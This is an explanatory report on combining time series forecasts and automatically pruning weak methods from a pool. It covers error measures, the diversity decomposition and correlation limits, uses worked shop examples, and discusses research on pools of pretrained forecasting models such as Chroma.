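# Forecast ensembles and the automatic pruning of poor methods in time series forecasting

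## What is a forecast ensemble, and what does pruning add to it?

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or the hourly load on a power grid. A forecast ensemble runs several forecasting methods on the same series and combines their outputs into one forecast, usually by averaging them. The pool is the set of candidate methods for a task, the members are the methods whose forecasts enter the average, and the combination is the average itself. Pruning automatically removes candidates from the pool before or during the combining, so no analyst has to inspect them one by one. Some authors call it trimming or pooling.

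One reason to use an ensemble is that it is hard to pick a single method. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the risk of relying on one model to uncertainty about the data, the model's parameters and its form. Combining forecasts spreads that risk, but it also brings bad forecasts into the average, which is a reason to prune. In *Forecasting large collections of time series*, Li, Li and Kang (2023) add that errors in estimating the weights do more damage when the pool is large.

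This report uses "ensemble" as Wang and colleagues do, to mean a group of separate methods that do not interfere with one another. They set aside two other uses of the word. Some forecasters alter one series in several ways, forecast each version and average the results. Others adjust the forecasts for individual shops so that they add up to the forecast for the whole chain.

### A short history

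In 1906 Francis Galton visited an ox-judging contest and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's weight. Forecasting research took up the idea in earnest in 1969, when Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the error variance of a combination of two forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets of forecasts in 1974. Clemen's 1989 review collected the early literature and discussed the awkward finding, which researchers still study, that a plain average often does better than more refined schemes. Wang and colleagues found that by 2021, 13.8% of the forecasting papers in the Web of Science database concerned combinations.

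Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants use many methods to forecast the same series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values that the entrants did not have. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran the first competition on 1,001 series and published the results with colleagues in 1982. Four more had followed by 2022. The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series from fields such as demographics, finance and industry, and its organisers asked for ranges as well as single numbers. Researchers have since reused the M4 data to develop and compare ways of combining forecasts.

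### What a forecast consists of

The forecast origin is the last observation available when the forecast is made, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead it covers. A point forecast gives one number for each step. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 80%. A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are the ends of an 80% interval. A shop that wants to run out of stock only one month in ten needs the 0.9 quantile of demand, which a point forecast doesn't provide. Most research on combining forecasts has nevertheless dealt with point forecasts.

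### The usual candidates

The naive method repeats the last observation. Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so last December's sales become the forecast for next December. Both methods are hard to beat on some data. On a random walk, a series whose steps are pure chance, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) simulates such a series and reports a typical error of 0.96 for the naive forecast, 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

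Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past observations, using weights that shrink exponentially as the observations get older. In the simplest form, the next forecast is α times the latest observation plus (1 − α) times the previous forecast, where α lies between 0 and 1. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. The usual abbreviation, ETS, stands for error, trend and seasonality.

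ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) first replaces the series with its period-to-period changes if the level drifts. It then forecasts with a linear function of recent values and recent forecast errors. The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced in 2000, builds its forecast from the last observation and a trend.

These families overlap. In the multi-author review *Forecasting* (2020), Philip Hans Franses and Sheik Meeran note that simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to one particular ARIMA model, and Dimitrios Thomakos notes that Theta can reproduce simple exponential smoothing with a drift. A pool of three methods may therefore produce fewer than three distinct forecasts.

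Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left, but the whole sum counts as one method in the pool. Their inputs include recent values, calendar dates and prices. Neural networks pass the same kinds of inputs through layers of adjustable weights. Forecasters usually fit ETS, ARIMA and Theta as local models, one series at a time, and often fit trees and neural networks as global models, on all the series together. Both machine-learning methods can fail badly on a rising series unless forecasters remove the trend first, because they have little ability to predict values outside the range of their training data.

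A pretrained model, or time series foundation model, is a neural network trained once on a large outside corpus of series. It can then forecast a new series from that series' history without further fitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models usually have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, and that extra training on the target dataset consistently improved accuracy. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), the newest models also accept outside variables, such as weather or prices, without retraining.

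Pretrained models have raised the standard for a strong single candidate. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compared public results on 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark as of July 2026. Each score is a method's error relative to seasonal naive, averaged over the tasks, so seasonal naive scores 1. An automatic ARIMA scored 0.912, the best neural network without outside pretraining 0.816, and the pretrained Chronos-2 0.485. In the earlier benchmarks surveyed in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), however, pretrained models did not surpass carefully tuned task-specific ones, and they did worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

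### Training data, validation window and test data

To compare methods fairly, forecasters fit each method's parameters to only part of the historical data, called the training data. They use a later period, the validation window, to judge, weight or prune the methods. The test data come last, and forecasters use them only for the final score. With 60 months of sales, a forecaster might train on months 1 to 36, validate on 37 to 48 and test on 49 to 60.

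An outlier or a sudden shift in level may make a poor model look good in a single test window. Rolling-origin evaluation therefore repeats the test from successive dates. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) gives an example with a series of 25 observations and a horizon of three steps. The forecaster fits the model to the first 15 observations and forecasts numbers 16 to 18, then adds observation 16, refits, and forecasts 17 to 19. The last of the eight origins is observation 22. The procedure yields 24 forecast errors, but they concern only ten different observations, so they provide less independent evidence than errors on 24 different observations would. The training data can grow with each step, as here, or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest observation.

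Leakage occurs when information from the future gets into the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show how much it can distort a comparison, using a random walk that they split into smoother components before forecasting. When they split each training period separately, the method's typical error was 5.65, far worse than the naive forecast's 3.46. When they split the whole series at once, including the test period, the error fell to 3.12, apparently better than the theoretical optimum. An ensemble would keep such a method after pruning and give it a large weight.

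Pretrained models raise a similar problem, because their training data may already contain the outcomes to be forecast. Chen and Wang recommend scoring each model on observations from after its documented training cutoff.

### Measuring the error

The error of a point forecast is the actual value minus the forecast. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so one large error can outweigh many small ones. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is the "typical error" in the two simulations above. Both measures depend on the units of the series, so averaging either one across some series in tonnes and others in euros means little.

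Percentage measures try to remove the units. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, averages 200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|). It becomes unstable when both values are near zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that the measures in the first and third M competitions, sMAPE among them, could be infinite, undefined or misleading on quite ordinary data. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, instead:

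MASE = (mean absolute error of the forecast) / (mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts on the training data)

Suppose a shop sells 100, 104, 98, 103 and 108 units in five months. The month-to-month changes are 4, 6, 5 and 5 in size, so the naive method's mean absolute error on the training data is 5. Method A forecasts 106 units for the sixth month, and the shop sells 110. The absolute error is 4, so the MASE is 4/5 = 0.8 and the sMAPE is 3.7%. A MASE below 1 means that the error is smaller than the naive method's average error on the training data. Method A still did worse than the naive method in month six, because a naive forecast of 108 would have missed by only 2. For seasonal data, forecasters often divide by the seasonal naive method's error instead.

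Quantile forecasts need a measure that weights errors differently depending on their direction. For the quantile at level τ, the quantile loss is τ times the error when the actual value is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) times the error when it is below. If the 0.9 quantile forecast is 120 and the shop sells 110, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If it sells 130, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The GIFT-Eval scores above are averages of such losses, relative to those of seasonal naive.

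Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, they are too narrow. Very wide intervals easily reach the target coverage, so forecasters also use an interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each outcome outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

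### From the pool to the final forecast

A typical ensemble with pruning runs through these steps:

1. Build the pool by choosing the candidate methods and their settings.
2. Fit every candidate to the training data and forecast the validation window, from several origins if the series is long enough.
3. Prune the candidates that fail the rule. The rule may look at their past errors, at how far their forecasts differ from the others, or at both.
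4. Set the weights of the remaining members, either equal or learned from the validation forecasts.
5. Refit the members on the training data and the validation window together, so that the most recent observations count.
6. Forecast the future from the latest observation and combine the results.

The order of these steps varies. Some rules ignore past errors and drop extreme values from the final set of forecasts, which makes pruning the last step. Some weighting schemes can set a method's weight to zero, which combines pruning and weighting in one step. A pretrained model used zero-shot needs no refitting, because new observations become part of its input.

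### Selecting, combining and pruning

A forecaster can use the same pool to select the single method with the best validation score, combine all the methods, or combine only those left after pruning. Suppose the shop's pool holds four methods, A to D, and month six serves as a very short validation window. The actual value is 110, and every combination below uses equal weights.

| Forecast for month six | Value | Absolute error | MASE |
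|---|---|---|---|
| A | 106 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | 104 | 6 | 1.2 |
| C | 117 | 7 | 1.4 |
| D | 133 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Average of A, B, C and D | 115 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Average of A, B and C | 109 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average of A and B | 105 | 5 | 1.0 |

Selection keeps A, which has an error of 4. The average of all four is slightly worse because D pulls it upwards. Without D, the average misses by 1, less than any single method. Removing C as well brings the error back to 5, even though C is less accurate than A or B, because A and B are both too low and C was offsetting them. A pruning rule can therefore fail by removing too few methods or too many, and ranking the methods by accuracy is not enough to determine where to stop.

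The table also makes pruning look better than it is, because it scores each subset on month six, the same month that revealed D's error. The shop needs a forecast for month seven, and that error may have been a one-off.

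## Why can an average beat the forecasts it is made from?

In the shop's month-six table, the average of A, B and C missed by 1 unit, while each method alone missed by at least 4. Averaging forecasts also averages their errors, and errors with opposite signs cancel. How much they cancel depends on how large each method's error is and how much of the error the methods share.

### Errors on opposite sides of the outcome

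Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use the word bracketing for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. Methods A and C bracketed the outcome when they forecast 106 and 117 units and the shop sold 110. Their average, 111.5, missed by 1.5. Methods A and B, at 106 and 104, were both too low, and their average missed by 5, the mean of their errors of 4 and 6. In absolute error, averaging two forecasts therefore does as well as picking one at random would on average if both fall on the same side of the outcome, and always does better if they bracket it.

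The average of two forecasts that bracket the outcome can still be less accurate than the better of the two. A and D also bracketed the outcome, but their average missed by 9.5, while A alone missed by 4. If the two errors have opposite signs and sizes a and b, with a the smaller, the average misses by (b − a)/2. The average therefore beats the better forecast only if b is less than 3a. Since A missed by 4, the other forecast's error must be less than 12. C's error was 7, but D's was 23.

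In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants wrongly expected the average of two people's estimates to be only as accurate as a typical single judge. This mistake became less common as participants saw or assumed more bracketing.

Forecasting methods rarely bracket the outcome as neatly as A and C. According to a review by Wang and colleagues, the methods in a combination usually learn from overlapping data and work in similar ways, so they tend to err in the same direction. Averaging can still reduce the squared error, because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately.

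### Average error minus diversity

For squared errors there is an exact formula for the gain. Let e₁ to e_M be the errors of the M members at one time step, and let ē be their mean, which is the error of the equal-weights combination. Each member's error is ē plus a deviation from ē. When we square these sums and average them over the members, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations add up to zero:

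mean(eᵢ²) = ē² + mean((eᵢ − ē)²)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the squared error of the combination:

ē² = mean(eᵢ²) − mean((eᵢ − ē)²)

The actual value cancels out of the last term, which depends only on how far each member's forecast lies from the combination. Averaging over all the time steps then gives

MSE of the combination = average member MSE − diversity

where MSE is the mean squared error. To compute the diversity, take the mean squared difference between the forecasts of each pair of members, add up these values over all pairs, and divide by M². With two members that always differ by 6, for example, each lies 3 from their average, so the diversity is 9, which is 36/4.

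Krogh and Vedelsby derived the formula for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and called the diversity term "ambiguity". *Forecast with Forecasts* (Kang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) wrote the formula for forecasts over several steps, with the diversity term as a sum over pairs of methods. It allowed unequal weights, with each pair counting in proportion to the product of its two weights. The version with M² is the equal-weights case, which *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (Wang, Kang and Li, 2022) uses to prune a pool.

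A second shop illustrates the formula. Its four methods are also labelled A to D but are unrelated to the first shop's, and its validation window covers four months. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | −4 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 174 |

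The mean squared difference is 1 between A and B, 26 between A and C, and 25 between B and C. These add up to 52, so the diversity of the three is 52/9, or 5.78. Their average MSE is 6.33, and the combination's MSE is the difference, 0.56 before rounding. The same calculation for other subsets gives:

| Members | Average member MSE | Diversity | MSE of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 48.25 | 35.19 | 13.06 |
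| A, B and C | 6.33 | 5.78 | 0.56 |
| A and B | 4.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| A and C | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |

D contributes far more diversity than any other method, but it raises the average member MSE by even more, so dropping it helps. C is the worst of the remaining three, yet dropping it raises the error from 0.56 to 4.25 because A and B make nearly the same forecasts. Dropping B instead lowers the error slightly, although B's MSE is only half of C's. Four months are too few to trust a difference as small as 0.06.

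Diversity cannot be negative, so the combination's MSE is never higher than the average MSE of its members. It can still be higher than the MSE of the best member. The average of all four methods has an MSE of 13.06, which is well below the members' average of 48.25 but above A's MSE of 4.

The members' disagreement can be measured before the outcome is known, so the formula also gives a minimum for their average squared error in advance. Suppose three methods forecast 100, 110 and 150 units for next month. Their diversity is 467, so the average of their squared errors will be at least that large, however many units the shop sells. Strong disagreement therefore guarantees that some of the forecasts are far off. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that methods that agree can also all be wrong.

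### Is more diversity always better?

If two combinations have the same average member MSE, the one with more diversity has the smaller error. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that members should disagree as much as possible while remaining accurate individually. But most ways of making members disagree also change their accuracy. In one of their experiments, five neural networks learned a simple step-shaped curve from 200 examples. To make the networks differ, the researchers withheld a different part of the examples from each. The average of the five was no more accurate with 40 examples withheld from each network than with none. In other set-ups, withholding examples improved accuracy in some and not in others.

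In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) object to the many methods that try to maximise diversity. They describe a trade-off between diversity and the members' own errors, which D illustrates well.

Wood and colleagues also warn that the formula above holds only for squared errors and arithmetic means, although other authors often cite it to explain why all ensembles work. They derive similar formulas for several other measures of error, but these require combining the forecasts differently. For one common measure of the error in predicted probabilities, the forecasts are combined with a rescaled geometric mean. The absolute errors behind MASE have no such exact formula for the plain average, but the bracketing result still holds. The average forecast's absolute error is never larger than the mean absolute error of its members, and it is smaller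 whenever some members are too high and others too low.

### Bias and variance

*Why does forecast combination work so well?* (Atiya, 2020), written after combinations had done very well in the M4 competition, explains the same gain in terms of bias and variance. A method's bias is its average error, and its variance measures how much its errors fluctuate around that average. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance, and a combination can reduce both bias and variance. According to the summary of this result in Wang and colleagues' paper on trimming, the variance falls further when the members are less correlated.

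In the second shop, A and B are each 2 units too low on average, and C is 3 too high. The average squared bias of the three is 5.67, but their combination has a bias of 1/3 in size, so its squared bias is 0.11. The variance falls much less, from an average of 0.67 to 0.44, so almost all the gain comes from biases that offset each other.

A forecaster who looked only at correlations would miss this gain. The errors of B and C rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, the highest possible value. C would therefore look like a copy of B, even though their forecasts differ by 5 units every month.

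Offsetting biases help only as long as they last. If A were certain to stay 2 units too low, the shop could add 2 to A's forecast and would not need to combine forecasts. If C's bias disappeared next month, the average of A, B and C would be too low again.

### The floor set by shared errors

Now suppose that no member is biased, so that the MSE equals the variance. Suppose also that all M members have the same error variance s² and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. Squaring the average error produces M terms of size s² and M(M − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by M²:

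variance of the average = [M s² + M(M − 1) r s²] / M² = s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

The second part shrinks as the pool grows, but the first part, rs², stays. With s² = 1, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Averaging two members whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 gives a more accurate forecast than averaging any number of equally accurate members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. This is the main argument for seeking different kinds of method rather than more of them.

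The top row is the ideal case of independent errors. *When Networks Disagree* (Perrone and Cooper, 1992) showed that the average of M such members has only 1/M of their average MSE, so a large enough pool could in principle make the error as small as one likes. In the paper's experiments with neural networks that recognised capital letters, the gains levelled off after six or eight networks because further ones made much the same mistakes. Most of the improvement can come from the first few members, and averaging just two networks gave a striking gain.

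Real members differ in accuracy and in how they correlate. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) gives the general version for unbiased forecasts. The variance of the average is 1/M times the members' mean variance plus (M − 1)/M times their mean covariance, where the covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. With ten members, the covariances have 90% of the weight. Strongly negative correlations would push the error towards zero, but the average correlation in a large pool cannot be strongly negative. Two errors can have a correlation of −1, but the average among ten cannot be below −1/9, because three or more errors cannot all be opposites of one another.

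In practice, the correlations between forecast errors are usually positive and often high. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined predictions of real GDP since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of human experts. Only one of the 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1.

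Elliott gives two reasons why forecasters make similar errors. They tend to have similar information, and an event that nobody could foresee affects all their errors. If a sudden strike closes a shop for a week, every method in the pool will forecast too many sales. Elliott also proves that when errors consist of a shared part and individual parts with no common factor of their own, the mean squared error of the average approaches the variance of the shared part as the pool grows. A better choice of methods can remove errors that come from similar models, but not those caused by the strike.

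### When the average beats its best member

The floor explains why averaging has limits, but a plain average still often beats even its best member. Käso's explanation is that the members of real pools tend to be similarly accurate. When they are, the typical member is only slightly worse than the best one, so even modest cancellation of errors is enough for the average to beat the best.

Käso turns this into a limit on the average correlation. Let q be the error variance of the best member divided by that of the worst. The average of M members should beat the best one if their average correlation is no higher than (Mq − 1)/(M − 1). With five members and q = 0.8, the limit is 0.75, so the methods can be quite similar. With q = 0.4, it drops to 0.25, and few real pools would qualify. The limit relies on an upper bound that can fail in unusual cases, but it is cautious because it treats every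 member as if it were as inaccurate as the worst. A looser limit replaces the worst variance with the midpoint between the best and worst variances.

Käso tested both limits on all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, averaging the best 5, 10 or 15 of the 25 forecasts available for each series. Below the strict limit, the average had a lower error variance than its best member in at least 97% of cases in every group of series. Between the two limits, this happened in 71.5% of cases on average. Above the looser limit it seldom happened, and in most groups it did so in only a few percent of cases.

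These results compare error variances, so they leave out bias. Käso also computed the correlations from the same errors that determined which averages won. The test therefore shows that the algebra describes real forecast errors well, but not that a forecaster could have known in advance which averages would win.

### When a weaker member pays its way

A pool usually contains some methods that are less accurate than the rest. To see whether one of them would help, start with an equal-weights combination of M members whose error is e, and add member k with error e_k. The new combination has the error (M e + e_k)/(M + 1). Squaring this and comparing it with the old MSE shows that the new member lowers the error exactly when

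mean(e_k²) + 2M · mean(e · e_k) < (2M + 1) · mean(e²)

Perrone and Cooper published this condition in an equivalent form. The first term is the newcomer's own MSE. The second is negative if the newcomer and the existing combination tend to err in opposite directions, which offsets some of the newcomer's inaccuracy. The right-hand side is small when the combination is already good, so a good combination is harder to improve.

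In the second shop, the average of A and B has an MSE of 4.25. C's MSE is 10, and the mean product of its errors with those of the average is −5.5. The left-hand side is therefore 10 − 4 × 5.5 = −12, and the right-hand side is 5 × 4.25 = 21.25, so adding C lowers the average's MSE. Adding D to A, B and C raises it, because the left-hand side is 174 + 6 × 5 = 204 and the right-hand side is 3.89. Adding B to A and C raises the MSE slightly, with 3 on the left and 2.5 on the right, even though B is more accurate than C.

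For unbiased forecasts, the condition determines how much worse an added forecast can be and still improve the average. Suppose one existing forecast has an error variance of 1, the added forecast has an error variance of v, and their errors have correlation r. The condition becomes v + 2r√v < 3. If the errors are independent, even a forecast with almost three times the error variance improves the average. With a correlation of 0.8, v must be below about 1.23, which corresponds to a typical error only 11% larger.

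The requirement becomes stricter in larger pools. The next table shows the variance below which the newcomer helps. It assumes that all existing members have a variance of 1 and that every pair of errors, including those with the newcomer, has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 1 existing member | 5 existing members | 10 existing members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
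| 0.4 | 1.90 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

When an ensemble already has ten highly correlated members, an eleventh improves the average only if it is almost as accurate as they are, or differs from them more than they differ from one another. Adding a slightly weaker method does little harm, though, because it gets only one-eleventh of the weight. A few months of validation data will rarely show whether a borderline method would help, but a method like D stands out at once.

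Equal weights also make the test stricter than necessary, because the new forecast must count as much as each of the others. In the two-forecast case with a correlation of 0.8, a forecast with a variance of up to about 1.56 could still help if its weight were small enough. Above that, the best non-negative weight is zero, which fits Krogh and Vedelsby's observation that a member can be too inaccurate, or too closely correlated with the others, to be given any weight.

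## How is a pool of different methods built?

A good pool contains methods that are similarly accurate but make different errors. To make the errors differ, forecasters can vary the kind of model, its settings, its training data, its inputs, the random numbers used in training, or the number of series it is trained on. Each change makes some errors less alike but leaves others shared.

| What differs | Errors that become less alike | What the members still share |
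|---|---|---|
| Model family | Wrong assumptions about trend, seasonality or the effect of inputs | The history, and events that nothing in it foretells |
| Settings of one family | One unlucky choice, such as reacting too fast to new data | The family's assumptions |
| Training data | Noise in particular observations | The form of the model and, usually, most of the history |
| Inputs | A missing or misleading input | Events that none of the inputs reflects |
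| Random seed | The random starting point and order of training | Data, inputs and form, and so most of the bias |
| Local or global fitting | Noise in a short series, or a poor fit to an unusual one | The recent past of the series to be forecast |

### One family or several

A pool could consist only of exponential smoothing methods. Combining three kinds of trend (none, steady, or levelling off) with three kinds of seasonality (none, a fixed number of units, or a fixed percentage) gives nine variants. Their forecasts differ in how the trend continues and how large the December peak will be, but all nine are based on the series' own past values.

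Suppose a shop's sales have been steady at 100 units, and a price rise then cuts them to 80 for good. In the first month, every variant of exponential smoothing forecasts 100 and misses by 20, so averaging them gains nothing. In the second month, simple exponential smoothing forecasts 96, 90 or 84 units, depending on whether α is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. These forecasts differ a lot, but all are too high. A variant with a trend might extrapolate the fall and forecast fewer than 80, which would help in the second month but not in the first. A gradient-boosted tree with the planned price as an input could predict part of the fall, provided its training data include earlier price changes.

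Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, built a much more varied pool of 14 methods to forecast 94 measurements of intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours. Two were trivial, one repeating the last value and the other always forecasting the training average. The rest were a linear model, nine neural networks of various designs, and two pretrained models, Moirai and TiRex-2. The researchers later added gradient-boosted trees, ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

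Even in the original pool, the average correlation between two members' errors was 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the hospital database. Between versions of a single network with different settings, the correlation was at least 0.965. If the members were unbiased and equally accurate, averaging any number of them could remove at most 3.5% of the error variance at a correlation of 0.965, but up to 15% at 0.85. The 14-member combination, with weights fitted separately for each measurement, had a mean squared error 6.1% to 11.0% below that of the best single member.

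A model's family is only a rough guide to diversity. Several members were transformers, a type of neural network, but the correlations among them covered the same range as those between families. Fracarolli and Riezler found that how a model was trained mattered more than its family. Random subsets of four to six members achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so the pool didn't need to be large.

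### Settings, seeds, data and inputs

Varying one model takes less computation than building several. In *Infinite forecast combinations based on Dirichlet process*, Ren, Kang and colleagues (2023) produced a pool from one training run of an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. They changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network's weights) and saved copies of the network during the run. On the weekly series of the M4 competition, a combination of ten or fewer copies did worse than a single LSTM trained at a fixed rate. With 50 copies the error was nearly half that of the single network, and beyond 60 the improvement slowed. The size of the gain is doubtful because the researchers included the test period when they rescaled the data, which is a form of leakage. All the copies also used the same few past values as inputs.

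Changing only the random seed changes a model's assumptions even less. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training examples. When Fracarolli and Riezler combined four copies of one network, each trained with a different seed, the error was 1% to 8% lower than the best copy's. Combining different models lowered the error by a further 4% to 14%.

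Another way is to change the data. In bagging, each copy of a model trains on a different random sample of the data. The order of a time series matters, so forecasters often separate out the trend and seasonality, reshuffle blocks of what remains, and put the series back together. They can also add up monthly sales into quarters, forecast the quarters, and divide the result among the months. Quarterly totals contain less noise and make a slow trend easier to detect, but they hide differences between months. Wang and colleagues cite "wisdom of the data" as a name for such methods, though their review does not cover them. The resulting forecasts can enter a pool as separate members. Their estimation errors differ, but they all miss events that the original series gives no sign of.

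Altering the data can also make the forecasts worse. *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested several ways of altering the input series so that one pretrained model would produce many different forecasts. Mild changes added little diversity, while strong ones lowered forecast quality. Some types of change often raised the mean squared error by more than 20%.

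Giving methods different inputs can help even when the underlying data are the same. The trees that Fracarolli and Riezler added received the number of hours since the last real measurement as an input, while the neural networks had to infer it from a record of which values were missing. This is one reason the trees did well on rarely measured quantities such as laboratory values. On medication, however, the best neural network beat them by 2.4% to 9.6%.

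Local and global models make different mistakes because they learn from different amounts of data. A local model of a shop with 24 months of history has only two Decembers to estimate the Christmas peak from. A global model of 500 such shops has 1,000, so it estimates the typical peak much better. But its forecast for a shop in a ski resort may be too close to that typical peak, when the shop's own two Decembers would have given a more accurate one. Both models learn from the shop's latest sales, so an unusual month can mislead both.

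### Chroma: specialists made from one small model

Training a pool of pretrained models takes a lot of compute. In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) reduced it by training a small general model, the generalist, on a large mixed corpus and then briefly retraining copies of it on parts of the data. They called the resulting pools Chroma portfolios.

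The generalist uses the design of Chronos-Bolt, an existing pretrained model that reads a series in blocks of observations and forecasts nine quantiles for several steps at once. The researchers built it in sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 9 million parameters and trained each for 200,000 steps. They then divided the data once by frequency (more often than hourly, hourly, daily, weekly, and monthly or longer) and once by domain (energy, retail, transport, weather, web traffic and a mixed group). Each specialist started as a copy of the generalist and trained for 1,000 more steps on one part of the data.

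Those extra steps take a few minutes, or 0.5% of the generalist's training time. Training for up to 20,000 steps made no significant difference. By the paper's formula, making all eleven specialists this way takes about a tenth of the computing needed to train eleven models from scratch, and the specialists trained from scratch were no more accurate overall.

The researchers tested the portfolios on 27 datasets that the models had not trained on. For each dataset, they used the end of the training data as a validation window. They then either selected the single model with the lowest validation loss or combined several by greedy selection, which adds one model at a time. For comparison, they built portfolios of generalists that differed only by random seed. The table gives the MASE relative to one generalist with 1 million parameters.

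| Portfolio and method | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency specialists, combined | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.887 |
| Frequency specialists, best one selected | 0.920 | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Domain specialists, combined | 0.964 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| Domain specialists, best one selected | 0.973 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| Generalists with different seeds, combined | 0.974 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.928 |
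| Generalists with different seeds, best one selected | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.941 |
| Single generalist | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.961 |

Dividing the data by frequency gave about 5% lower MASE and 4% lower quantile loss than dividing it by domain. When combined, the domain specialists were at most about 1% better than generalists with different seeds. Most of the test datasets had low frequencies, such as monthly or yearly, so the advantage of dividing by frequency may differ on other data. The specialists trained on some datasets that the generalists lacked, but giving the generalists the same data had little effect.

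Combining the frequency specialists lowered MASE by only about 1% compared with selecting one of them. In quantile loss, selection was better at two of the four sizes. Kayaalp and colleagues doubt that this small advantage justifies running more models for every forecast.

They explain the weak results of the seed portfolios by bias and variance. They trained ten generalists of each size with different seeds and tested them on 10,000 artificial series without noise. For the model with 4 million parameters, the squared bias was 22.0 and the variance between seeds was 6.4. Averaging more seeds reduces only the variance, so even an unlimited number could have removed no more than 23% of the mean squared error. For the other sizes, the limit was between 13% and 29%. Specialists have different biases, so a suitable one can reduce the bias, which is the larger part of the error.

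A specialist can also do badly outside its own field. An hourly specialist can spoil a plain average of forecasts for yearly data, as method D spoiled the average of all four forecasts in the first shop. Replacing greedy selection with equal weights raised the average error (MASE) by 0.24, on a scale where seasonal naive scores 1, and weighting each model by its past performance raised it by 0.19. A pool of specialists therefore depends on pruning far more than a pool of generalists. When a task matched a specialist's frequency or domain, that specialist tended to receive a large weight, so a forecaster who knows the task could leave out most of the others from the start.

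With selection, a Chroma portfolio of 4-million-parameter models did about as well as the single models Chronos-Bolt Base (205 million parameters), Moirai-1.1 Large (311 million) and TimesFM-2.0 (500 million). Every model in the portfolio must first forecast the validation window, but after that only the selected one has to run. Retraining one generalist on the new dataset also gave accurate forecasts, but took nearly ten times as much computing.

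Those large models are no longer the strongest competitors. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares point forecasts on the same benchmark by their skill score, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than a simple baseline's. Chronos-2 scored 26.5, against 20.4 for Chronos-Bolt and 17.8 for Moirai-1.1. Chroma's comparison with large models therefore covers an earlier generation, and its main lesson is how to create useful differences between models with little compute.

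### Choosing from a bank of pretrained models

Forecasters can also build a pool from models that other organisations have already trained. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using such a pool. Model selection, which includes Chroma, picks one or a few models for each task. Adaptive fusion runs several models and weights them according to the series. Sequential fusion runs models in stages, so later choices can depend on earlier forecasts.

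ZooCast selects models for each new task without running the whole bank. In *One-Embedding-Fits-All*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first collected short pieces of series from the models' training data and looked for those on which each model did especially well. Pieces on which the models disagreed strongly were the most informative, because they had the widest gap between the best model and the average one. A separate neural network turned each piece into a list of numbers, and the average of a model's lists became its profile.

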